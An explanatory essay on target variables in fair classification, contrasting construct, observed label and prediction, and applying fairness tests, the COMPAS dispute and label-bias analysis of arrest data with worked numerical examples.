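# Construct, observed and prediction spaces: reasoning about target variables in fair classification

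## Labels, predictions and the common tests of group fairness

Fair classification research in machine learning studies whether predictions about people disadvantage some groups, such as a race or a gender, and how to measure the disadvantage. Courts, lenders and universities use such predictions when they set bail, grant loans and admit students. Analysts usually check a model by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes, but the records can be incomplete. For example, arrest records omit crimes that never led to an arrest.

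Some researchers therefore distinguish the *construct*, the quantity truly relevant to the task, from the *observed label*, the recorded value that stands in for it, and from the *prediction*, the model's output. The possible values of each make up the construct space, the observed space and the prediction space. Friedler and colleagues introduced the idea to fair machine learning. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, applied it to a model's target variable, writing Y' for the construct, Y for the label and Ŷ for the prediction. Much of the earlier work on fairness tests did not distinguish Y' from Y, and the tests are easier to follow starting with Y alone.

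### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier is a rule that assigns cases to categories. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning, which starts with past cases whose features and labels are known. The features, X, are facts available at the time of the decision, such as a defendant's age and number of earlier arrests. The label, Y, records what happened afterwards, for example 1 if police arrested the defendant again and 0 if they did not. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that turns X into a prediction, Ŷ, with few errors against Y. Engineers test the rule on past cases the algorithm did not use, again counting errors against Y, and then apply it to new people, for whom Y does not exist yet. Many models produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks a threshold above which a score counts as a yes.

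The label Y is both the target in training and the standard for testing. If Y differs from what the user cares about, the model can learn that difference, and testing on held-out cases will not reveal it because those cases have the same kind of label.

Comparing groups requires one more variable, the protected attribute Z, which records membership in a race, gender or other group. Analysts need Z even when the model does not use it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that deleting race from the features does little good because other features often predict it.

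Somebody also has to choose Y before the algorithm runs, and that choice is a decision about what matters. A judge passing sentence presumably wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, caught or not, but the available data cover only the crimes that came to official notice. A university wants students who will succeed there, but success is vague, so in an example from Yeom and Tschantz the modeller predicts graduation within six years. Another modeller might pick grades, but Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) warn in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that reducing the aims of higher education to future grade averages can fall short of the larger goal.

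### Four tests for groups and one for individuals

Let Z take the values 0 and 1 for two groups. Yeom and Tschantz write four common tests in one notation and interpret them all as tests on the recorded Y, since the people who proposed the tests evidently meant them to be computable.

**Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, holds when the two groups receive each prediction at the same rate:

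Pr(Ŷ = ŷ | Z = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = ŷ | Z = 1), for every value ŷ.

Demographic parity does not use the label, which is an advantage if one distrusts the label and a weakness otherwise. A firm can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Hardt and colleagues add that when outcome rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor.

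**Equalized odds**, the test that Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares people who have the same label:

Pr(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, Z = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, Z = 1), for all y and ŷ.

With yes/no predictions, equalized odds, also called error rate balance, requires the groups to have the same false positive rate (the share flagged among people with Y = 0) and the same false negative rate (the share missed among people with Y = 1). A model that reproduces Y exactly always passes. Its proposers count this in the test's favour, but whether it is an advantage depends on how good a label Y is.

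**Predictive parity** turns the condition around and compares people who received the same prediction:

Pr(Y = y | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = 0) = Pr(Y = y | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = 1), for all y and ŷ.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a narrower version that covers only people flagged as high risk. It requires the positive predictive value, the share of these people who turn out to have Y = 1, to be the same in both groups.

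**Calibration** applies when the prediction is a probability and the label is yes or no:

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = 0) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = 1) = ŷ, for every score ŷ that the model gives.

In each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 should have Y = 1. Chouldechova's definition drops the final "= ŷ" and requires only that a given score correspond to the same rate of Y = 1 in both groups, which suits scores that are not probabilities, such as those that run from 1 to 10. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity at a threshold. If the two groups' scores are distributed differently above the cut-off, their flagged members can differ in average risk even though each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

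All four tests compare group rates, so any of them can hold while particular people fare badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed **individual fairness**, the principle that people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes. A metric d gives the distance between any two people u and v for the task at hand, D measures how far apart two distributions are, and the condition is

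D(M(u), M(v)) ≤ d(u, v).

For a yes/no decision, with the statistical distance as D, two applicants at distance 0.1 under the metric d may differ by at most 0.1 in their chance of admission. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies this condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful classifier among those that do. Individual fairness also depends on a quantity that cannot be observed directly, the metric d. They want d to express the ground truth about who is similar, but concede that in practice it will probably be society's best approximation. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it publicly.

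### The COMPAS dispute

The choice between these tests became a public dispute in 2016. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now equivant), scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of recidivism, or reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Reporters at the newsroom ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them with criminal records, and counted every score of 5 or more as higher risk.

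ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that the tool's error rates differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low-risk score. COMPAS therefore failed equalized odds, and ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black people.

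According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the reporters had used statistics that ignored the groups' different rates of recidivism. Northpointe defended the score by pointing to predictive parity. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, police rearrested similar shares of the Black group (63%) and the white group (59%). Other analysts found the score well calibrated. Mitchell and colleagues connect the two positions to different points of view. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled higher-risk, while an official who has only the score cares how likely a person with that score is to reoffend.

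Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal *base rates* (the same share of people with Y = 1) or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people with Y = 1 have the same average score in both groups, and that people with Y = 0 do too. The last two generalise the equality of error rates. A score can approximately meet all three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

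For yes/no predictions Chouldechova gives an equation that shows where the pressure comes from. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates (p), they cannot have both the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR). In ProPublica's data, the base rate of rearrest was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A tool could have equal PPVs and equal false positive rates for the two groups, but by Chouldechova's calculation it would then have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants whom police later arrested.

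The gap in error rates matters in practice wherever a high score brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that sets one penalty for low scores and a larger one for high scores. She shows that, among people with Y = 0, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference in false positive rates. If a high score added a year in custody, then among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants would serve on average about eleven weeks more than white defendants.

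Neither side noticed a flaw in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people they could not follow for two years if those people had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. The file therefore held 998 too many recidivists, which raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

| | Black, as published | White, as published | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
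|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction. Northpointe's finding looks slightly weaker, because the gap in positive predictive value grows from four percentage points to six. Base rates still differ, so the two fairness criteria remain incompatible.

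Both sides used the same label. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a prediction of a new offence within two years. ProPublica measured this as a new *arrest* within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Kleinberg and colleagues also give future arrest as their example of the "correct" answer for a defendant. Chouldechova acknowledges that the outcome of interest is reoffending, which nobody observed. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so a fair number of the people with Y = 0 may have reoffended. She adds that if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, the findings of such fairness assessments may be misleading.

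### An invented example with known reoffenders

Real data do not include the true number of reoffenders, so they cannot show how far off the findings might be. An invented example can supply that number. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 300 people in each group reoffend. Police record 80% of the reoffenders in A and 50% of those in B. Everyone they record did reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
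|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (Y' = 1) | 300 | 300 |
| Have a recorded reoffence (Y = 1) | 240 | 150 |
| Reoffend without a record | 60 | 150 |

An analyst who has only the records sees base rates of 24% in A and 15% in B. Suppose first that a model reproduces the records perfectly, flagging the 240 people in A and the 150 in B who have one. It fails demographic parity because it flags 24% of A and 15% of B. It passes equalized odds because it makes no false positives or false negatives in either group. It passes predictive parity because everyone it flags has a record and nobody else does. If a flag is treated as a score of 1 and no flag as a score of 0, it passes calibration for the same reason.

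A more ordinary model makes mistakes. For example, it might flag 70% of the people with a record and 20% of the people without one in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. In A the model then flags 168 people with a record and 152 without, for a total of 320. In B it flags 105 and 170, for a total of 275. Demographic parity fails because the model flags 32% of A and 27.5% of B. Predictive parity fails by more, because 52.5% of the flagged people in A have a record, compared with 38.2% in B. If a flag is read as certainty, calibration also fails, as it must for any yes/no model that makes mistakes.

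The analyst would attribute the clash between equalized odds and predictive parity to unequal base rates, which is correct for the recorded data. But the actual reoffending rate is 30% in each group, which the analyst cannot tell from the records. If base rates were measured by reoffending, the theorem would not rule out a model that met both conditions.

None of these calculations used the number 300. If 240 people had reoffended in A and 150 in B, and police had caught every one, the records would be the same. They would also be the same if 500 people had reoffended in B and police had recorded 30% of them. In either case, the models would flag the same people, and every percentage in the last three paragraphs except the 30% base rates would stay the same. Hardt and colleagues call a test *oblivious* when it depends only on the joint distribution of the label, the prediction and the protected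 attribute. All four group tests are oblivious, and that distribution does not include how many people reoffended.

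## The three spaces and the three ways they have been defined

In the invented example, the 300 people who reoffended in each group belong to the construct, and the four group tests never use that number. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) gave such hidden quantities their own space in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, which traced much of the disagreement about fair algorithms to researchers conflating different spaces. Their construct space contained the personal qualities on which a decision should rest, such as diligence, rather than facts such as whether a person reoffends. Yeom and Tschantz defined the spaces differently in 2018, and Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian revised their own definitions in 2021, so "construct space" now has three meanings.

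### The definitions of 2016

Friedler and colleagues start from the principle behind individual fairness, that similar people should be treated similarly. Applying this principle requires a way to represent people and a measure of how similar they are. They therefore define each space as a metric space, which is a set of points with a distance between every two.

The **construct space** is CS = (P, d_P), where P is a set of people and d_P is a distance assumed to correctly capture how close two people are with respect to the task. It contains the features a decision-maker would use if she had full access to them, as they stand at the time she has chosen for the decision.

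The **observed space**, OS = (P̂, d̂), consists of the records she has and a distance between them. An observation process g turns each person p into a record, p̂ = g(p).

The **decision space** DS = (O, d_O) consists of a set of outcomes O and a distance d_O between them. Carrying out a task means finding a map from the people in P, or from their records in P̂, to O.

Their running example is college admissions. Suppose a college wants to admit applicants with potential, and takes grit (roughly, passion and perseverance towards a chosen goal) as a sign of it. Grit is in the construct space. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use surveys in which people rate themselves, and the survey score is in the observed space. The process g covers everything between an applicant's grit and her score, including how she understands the questions and how candidly she answers. The college's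 decision to admit or reject her is in the decision space.

The ideal outcome is o = f(X₁, X₂, …), where the Xs are construct features and nobody knows the function f. The algorithm learns a substitute, õ = f̃(Y₁, …, Yₗ), from observed features, and its designers hope that õ is close to o. An observed feature may be a noisy copy of one construct feature, a noisy mixture of several, or something unrelated to any of them. Some construct features may leave no trace in the records. (Yeom and Tschantz use the same letters differently: their X is a recorded feature and their Y is the recorded label.)

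Friedler and colleagues give five examples of how the spaces line up:

| Construct space | Observed space | Decision space |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | IQ score | College performance |
| High school success | Grade point average (GPA) | College performance |
| Propensity to commit crime | Crime in the family's history | Recidivism |
| Aversion to risk | Age | Recidivism |
| Knowledge of the job | Years spent in similar work | Productivity once hired |

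### Outcomes without a record

The second row is odd because it treats two similar things differently. Success in high school is a construct, with grades as its imperfect record, but performance in college sits in the decision space and has no record. A college that trains a model must have recorded its past students' performance somehow, and college grades are presumably no better a record of success than high school grades are. The recidivism rows have the same gap. They include family history as a proxy for the propensity to commit crime, but the scheme has no place for rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. That proxy was the weak point in the data on both sides of the COMPAS dispute.

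The decision space also contains several kinds of thing. In the admissions example it may hold the yes/no decisions, the applicants' predicted potential or their predicted performance, while in the table it holds performance itself. Friedler and colleagues describe its contents in the admissions example as "potentially unobservable", but later write that their framework has a single "truly observable" decision space. "Truly observable" fits the admission decisions, which anyone can check. "Potentially unobservable" fits an applicant's performance in college, which no one can observe when the decision is made, or at any later time if the college rejects her.

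The later remark comes from their discussion of an example by Dwork and colleagues, in which an employer interviews underqualified minority candidates so that the interview stage looks fair, and then hires only white applicants. Friedler and colleagues count only the hires as decisions, so the discrimination is visible. This is a good reason to have a single space for decisions, but it does not help with the outcomes that decisions are meant to bring about. Lecture notes on the paper, the University of Washington's *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2020), put outcomes and decisions in the same "outcome or decision space". Which candidates will turn up every day for three months and which ones the employer will hire are both points in that space.

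### Four spaces, or three for the target alone

The 2021 version of the framework separates features from decisions, and within each it separates constructs from observations. That makes four spaces. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, a critique of the field, illustrate them with college and credit:

- The construct feature space has qualities such as intelligence or frugality.
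- The observed feature space has their measurable proxies, such as IQ or the ratio of debt to credit.
- The construct decision space has college success or creditworthiness.
- The observed decision space has college GPA or loan default.

The framework now has two observation processes, one for features and one for decisions, so it can represent errors in the record of college success. The term "decision" is broad here, since the 2021 version's example of an observed decision is a student's grade average after the first year, which no admissions officer decides. The algorithm maps observed features to observed decisions, so its predictions are in the same space as the recorded labels, although the usual fairness tests compare the two.

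Yeom and Tschantz keep three spaces but apply all of them to the target, with Y' as its construct value, Y as its observed value and Ŷ as its predicted value. They rename the decision space the prediction space, and they mention the input features X but rarely use them. They present this as the framework of Friedler and colleagues, but in the 2016 version the construct was an input to the decision rather than what the model tries to predict.

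Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that their version deals only with group fairness, whereas the 2016 version can also deal with individual fairness because it has distances between individual people. The change gives them random variables whose distributions they can compare across groups, and a clear separation between Y and Ŷ.

A *feature construct* is a quality that should inform the decision, such as grit. A *target construct* is the result that the decision-maker wants to predict, such as success at university. Errors in measuring the two have different effects. If the grit survey is poor but the label for university success is sound, the model loses information, and tests against the label can show that it predicts badly, perhaps for one group in particular. If the label is poor, the tests are unreliable as well as the model, because both depend on that label.

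### One case in all three versions

Two invented students, Ana and Ben, both have a grit of 8 out of 10. Ana rates herself 8 on the survey, but Ben is harder on himself and gives himself a 6. The university's model gives Ana an 80% chance of graduating within six years and Ben 60%. The university admits everyone above 50%, so both get in. They do equally well, but Ben transfers in his third year and graduates elsewhere, so the university's file lists him as not having graduated.

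| | 2016 version | 2021 version | Yeom and Tschantz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grit | Construct space | Construct feature space | No place |
| Survey score | Observed space | Observed feature space | X, set aside |
| Success at university | Decision space | Construct decision space | Construct space (Y') |
| Recorded graduation | Decision space | Observed decision space | Observed space (Y) |
| Predicted chance | Decision space | Observed decision space | Prediction space (Ŷ) |
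| Offer of a place | Decision space | Observed decision space | Outside the scheme |

The 2016 version describes the survey's error well. If grit is all that matters for the task, Ana and Ben are at distance 0 in the construct space and distance 2 in the observed space. Whether the university treats them alike depends on what the decision space contains. Their offers are identical, but their predicted chances differ by 0.2, and with a cut-off of 70% Ben would not have received an offer. The 2016 version cannot describe the error in Ben's graduation record, because his success and the record of it are both outcomes in one space, with no observation process between them.

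The 2021 version can express both the survey's error, which lies between the two feature spaces, and the record's error, which lies between the two decision spaces. The model's own errors are more awkward to express, because Ben's missing graduation, his 60% and his offer are all in the observed decision space. An analyst who wants to compare them has to add her own labels.

In Yeom and Tschantz's notation, where 1 means success, Ben has Y' = 1, Y = 0 and Ŷ = 0.6, while Ana has Y' = 1, Y = 1 and Ŷ = 0.8. The difference between Ben's Y' and Y shows that his record is wrong, but the notation does not show why his prediction is lower than Ana's, because it does not include the survey.

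Some research therefore needs the feature spaces. *Representation Fidelity* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) compares the form on which a bank bases a loan decision with the applicant's own description of herself, and places this comparison between the construct feature space and the observed feature space. For example, the length of time an applicant has held her current job may predict repayment for most people and still misrepresent someone who has just changed jobs. The paper's test collection has 30,000 self-descriptions, all synthetic texts derived from the records of a German credit dataset, so it can be used to measure how well a method detects mismatches but not how often real forms misdescribe real applicants.

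The names have also changed. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) builds on the framework but uses "feature space" only for the abstract criteria and contrasts it with the observed space. The 2021 version also has a feature space for observed features.

### The prediction and the decision

None of the three versions has a separate space for what a person does with a prediction. Yeom and Tschantz leave the final decision out on purpose, because their paper is about the fairness of the model, not the whole process in which judges or admissions officers weigh its output with other considerations.

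Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, think that this is the wrong place to look for unfairness. On their view a prediction does nothing to anyone until somebody acts on it, so COMPAS scores create racial discrimination only when judges use them. They write D for the decision and show with a loan how the same prediction can lead to different ones. Let p be the predicted chance that the applicant repays, α the bank's profit if she does, β its loss if she defaults, and γ what it could earn by using the money elsewhere. Lending is worth more than not lending when pα − (1 − p)β > γ, that is, when

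p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Suppose the bank stands to lose 40 on a default and could earn 1 elsewhere. If a repaid loan earns a profit of 10, the threshold for the chance of repayment is 41/50, or 82%, and an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying is refused. If a higher interest rate raises the profit to 20, the threshold falls to 41/60, about 68%, and the same applicant gets the loan even though the prediction has not changed. A decision rule that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another.

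Scantamburlo and colleagues make the modeller responsible for giving the decision-maker a sound prediction and the information needed to use it fairly. The decision-maker chooses which groups to compare, which fairness measure to apply and how much profit to give up for it. But Scantamburlo and colleagues use a single Y for the target and do not divide it into construct and label. A full account of admissions needs four variables, the construct Y', the label Y, the prediction Ŷ and the decision D. Findings about Ŷ apply to how people are treated only to the extent that D follows Ŷ. An automatic cut-off follows it closely, but a judge who weighs the score against other things perhaps does not.

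### What kind of thing a construct is

The word "construct" comes from the social sciences. Friedler and colleagues thank Nicholas Diakopoulos and Solon Barocas for pointing them to work on constructs, which inspired the name. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, define constructs as abstractions that describe phenomena of theoretical interest, such as socioeconomic status or the risk of recidivism. Researchers cannot measure constructs directly and must infer them from what they can observe, which always requires assumptions.

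Even measuring height requires decisions about what to measure. If a ruler has no systematic error, the average of many measurements approaches a person's true height. But someone still has to decide whether to include shoes, and sitting height may be the relevant quantity for a wheelchair user.

In the 2021 version, construct spaces represent the best current understanding of the factors involved in a task. They depend on present ideas about how to make the decision, unlike a Platonic ideal, which would exist whatever anyone thinks. This description fits grit rather well, because psychologists proposed the concept and may replace it with a better one. It fits reoffending less well. Someone has to decide which offences count and over what period, but after that, whether a person committed one is a fact, even if nobody ever finds out.

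Success at university is harder to define because people understand it differently. York, Gibson and Rankin (2015), in *Defining and Measuring Academic Success*, call the term amorphous and suggest that this may be why it is so widely used. The 249 leaders in academic and student affairs surveyed by Ithaka S+R's *Student Success* project put retention, graduation and course completion first. Students gave more varied answers in a survey reported by Inside Higher Ed: 59% chose their grade average, 54% greater knowledge, 53% finishing their course and 46% getting the job they wanted. In *More Than Grades*, Sundararaman, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that students at a large urban public university saw success as a personal journey directed at the future, which included the institution's measures but went beyond them.

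If success means finishing at this university, as it does for an administrator, Ben did not succeed, so Y' = 0 and his record is correct. But Ben wanted a degree and has one, so on his understanding Y' = 1 and the record is wrong. If students of one race transfer more often than others, the graduation label is distorted against them on Ben's understanding but accurate on the administrator's. More data on transfers would not settle which of them is right. The phrase "best current understanding" assumes there is one understanding to improve, but Ben and the administrator want different things from a university.

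Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs essentially contested, meaning that people understand them in several context-dependent and sometimes conflicting ways. Some research traditions insist on a single understanding before measurement, but Jacobs and Wallach think it more practical to require that researchers state which one they are measuring. This seems right for target constructs too, and it means that whoever is responsible for the university's aims should choose Y', even when a modeller picks Y. Jacobs and Wallach also consider the similarity of two people contested, so the "correct" distance d_P of 2016 depends on somebody having already settled what counts as similar. They say the same of race and gender, which supply the values of Z.

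Even when a construct is contested, researchers cannot define it however they like. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) describes the view of the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl that researchers validate a construct indirectly, through a theory of what it should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be. If a measure of success does not behave as the theory predicts, either the measure or the theory may be wrong.

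Poe and El Mestari would rather do without constructs. They object that the framework assumes decision-makers always want to satisfy abstract standards such as creditworthiness, when they may simply want to avoid loan defaults. This is fair, but the framework can accommodate it, since a lender who cares only about recorded default has a construct equal to the label (Y' = Y). They also object that unknowable spaces add only confusion. This is too strong for a case like reoffending, where the truth is hidden but definite. The objection has more force against someone who calls a label biased but will not say what the unbiased value would be.

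In practice the label often comes first. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, recruited through the researchers' own networks. They found that the data scientists built their targets out of whatever data they had, trading validity against simplicity, cost, ease of transfer to other settings and predictive accuracy. Some had hard cut-offs for accuracy but were flexible about validity. One, working on a model for university admissions, proposed to predict whether a student's college GPA would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that target in similar projects.

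## How to tell that a label departs from its construct

The data scientist who chose a college GPA above 3.0 as the target could test the model thoroughly without learning whether the target was a good one. To check a label, an analyst needs information from outside the dataset, such as how people recorded the label or a second measure of the same construct.

### Five steps

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) sketches questions for organisations deciding whether to use a predictive model. One example is a child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the agency should investigate. The questions and sample answers fit into five steps.

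1. **Name the construct.** Coston and colleagues suggest imagining an oracle that can answer anything about the future. A call worker would ask it whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.
2. **Name the label.** The agency's data do not contain that answer. They do show whether somebody reports the family again within, for example, six months, and whether the agency removes the child from home within two years.
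3. **Trace how people record the label.** A second report requires a neighbour, a relative or a professional to call. People sometimes call about children who are safe, and sometimes nobody calls about a child who is in danger. A removal requires an investigation first.
4. **Ask whether the recording differs by group.** Families of colour and poorer families are more likely to be the subject of a repeat report than other families with the same underlying risk.
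5. **Look for a second measure.** Vaithianathan and colleagues, whom Coston and colleagues cite, examined a screening tool that predicts removal from home. Children with high scores also had a heightened risk of going to hospital with an injury.

A second measure helps most if its errors have different causes from the first measure's. Hospital staff record injuries independently of the child-welfare agency, so the fifth step meets this condition fairly well. By contrast, Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with the scores of other tools that rely on arrests, which would give a false sense of security. The comparison should also cover each group separately, because a score could track injuries among all children and still overstate the risk for Black children.

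*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which covers models of hospital readmission, checks the target variable with one question, whether it is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Coston and colleagues prefer open questions because they worry that yes/no checklists discourage deliberation and encourage people to assume that the model will go ahead.

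### Four kinds of error

Random noise is usually the least harmful fault in a label because it tends to average out. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that if the label equals the construct plus independent noise, giving the model more features will generally improve its predictions of both the construct and the label.

Averaging over more data does not remove error that depends on group. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height but men do so more often and by more. A researcher who relied on the profiles would overestimate the average height difference between men and women, however many profiles she collected. Instruments can also have group-dependent error. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites pulse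 oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and whose accuracy varies by racial group.

Errors in yes/no labels can distort a comparison between groups even when the error rate is the same in both. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another, and police record half of the reoffenders in each. A model flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds with respect to the construct. An analyst who has only the records will count the unrecorded reoffenders as people who did not reoffend. If the model also flags 70% of them, she will find a false positive rate of 32.5% in the first group (260 of 800) and 25.6% in the second (230 of 900), and may wrongly conclude that the model is unfair to the first group.

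A label can also be an accurate record of the wrong quantity. An insurer may know exactly what a patient's medical care cost, but she may have needed much more care than she received. More accurate cost records would not help, so the modeller would need a different label. Arrest is harder to classify, because police records may be a nearly complete record of arrests, but as a record of offending they omit some offenders and include some innocent people.

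Finally, some outcomes are observed only for people who received a particular decision. A bank observes defaults only among the applicants it lends to, and a court observes rearrests only among the defendants it releases. Coston and colleagues cite evidence that assessing fairness only among these people can hide unfairness. In consumer lending, disparities were notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. In data on New York's stop-and-frisk policing, error rates could be equal among people the police stopped but differ significantly among the city's residents.

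The decision can also change the outcome. If an investigation leads to help for a family, the child may be safe because the agency investigated. A model trained on such cases may rate similar families as low-risk and recommend no investigation. Statisticians can correct for this if the data include every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Otherwise they can only put bounds on what would have happened.

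To locate an error, it helps to separate the stages between the construct and the file on which a model trains. Varshney (2020), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for IBM Research, adds two spaces after the observed space:

| Stage | From | To | What can go wrong | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Construct space | Observed space | Social bias | Construct validity: whether the measure captures what it should |
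| Sampling | Observed space | Raw data space | Wrong population or period | External validity: whether findings hold elsewhere |
| Data preparation | Raw data space | Prepared data space | Mistakes in processing, or tampering | Internal validity: whether findings hold even for the cases studied |

The COMPAS data went through all three stages. Measurement used arrest as a proxy for reoffending, sampling limited the data to two years of scores from one county, and preparation left in the surplus recidivists that Barenstein later found. Barenstein could correct the preparation error with the same records, but they did not include offences that never led to an arrest.

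### Arrest as a label for offending

An arrest usually requires somebody to notice a crime and the police to identify a suspect and act. Any of these steps may happen more often for one group than for another.

The evidence of unequal detection is clearest for offences that police find by looking for them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies that had a second measure that did not come from the police. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and ethnographic observation to estimate who was delivering illegal drugs. Because police concentrated their resources in certain areas, they arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did. Cai and colleagues estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

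Recent validation studies of risk tools have therefore often used only arrests for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons why researchers trust these arrests more. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of the people arrested. Several earlier analyses found that police arrested Black violent offenders at lower rates than white ones. Police also have much less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones.

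Fogliato and colleagues tested the assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The second measure was the incident report, which exists whether or not police arrest anyone.

After accounting for state, Fogliato and colleagues found similar arrest rates for Black and white offenders for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, arrest rates were generally higher for white offenders, mainly because arrest rates were lower in police jurisdictions where a larger share of offenders were Black. They suggest that police may put fewer resources into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and that Black communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less with the police.

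They also tried to isolate the role of race with a regression that controlled for features such as injuries, weapons and location. The estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size and direction depending on which crimes they included. They take this as a sign that the simple models common in this research are misspecified.

Incident reports are an imperfect second measure, because they omit crimes that nobody reported to the police. The true share of violent crimes that lead to an arrest is therefore probably lower than in the data, and the missing crimes may not be spread evenly across groups. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that this dataset alone is not enough to correct the bias in arrest data. They also raise a concern beyond race, which is that arrest rates vary so much between types of offence that a tool trained on arrests could severely underestimate the risk of reoffending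 for some people, such as sex offenders.

The direction of the error therefore depends on the crime, so a label that covers every kind of arrest combines errors in opposite directions. Police in Seattle were more likely to arrest Black offenders for drug offences, while police in these 16 states were more likely to arrest white offenders for assault and robbery.

Unequal detection also affects a model's features, because past arrests depend on detection just as future ones do. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe this with a causal graph in which both behaviour and neighbourhood influence arrest. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. She is also more likely to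 be arrested again if she offends. A model that includes neighbourhood can therefore raise her score and predict arrests accurately, even when her risk of offending is lower.

They derive a general condition from this. It applies when, with the model's other features held fixed, an extra feature is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the construct, or the reverse. If the model's prediction is linear in that feature, leaving it out will reduce the average squared error with respect to the construct. An analyst can calculate the correlation with the label from her data, but she usually has to make an assumption about the correlation with the construct.

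### When the size of the error is unknown

An analyst who has no second measure can still use sensitivity analysis to ask how large the label's error would have to be to change her conclusion. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) developed this method for fairness measures.

A simple version needs four quantities for each group. Let N be the number of people without a record of reoffending and F the number of those people whom the model flags. Let h be the number of hidden reoffenders among the N, and s the share of the hidden reoffenders whom the model flags. If everyone with a record did reoffend, the false positive rate with respect to the construct is

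FPR′ = (F − s × h) / (N − h).

The analyst knows N and F but has to assume values for h and s. In the earlier invented example, the model that made mistakes had an F/N of 152/760 in A and 170/850 in B, or 20% in both, and h was 60 in A and 150 in B. If s can be anything from 0 to 1, the true false positive rate is between 13.1% and 21.7% in A and between 2.9% and 24.3% in B. Because these ranges overlap, even an analyst who knew the detection rates could not tell which group had more false positives.

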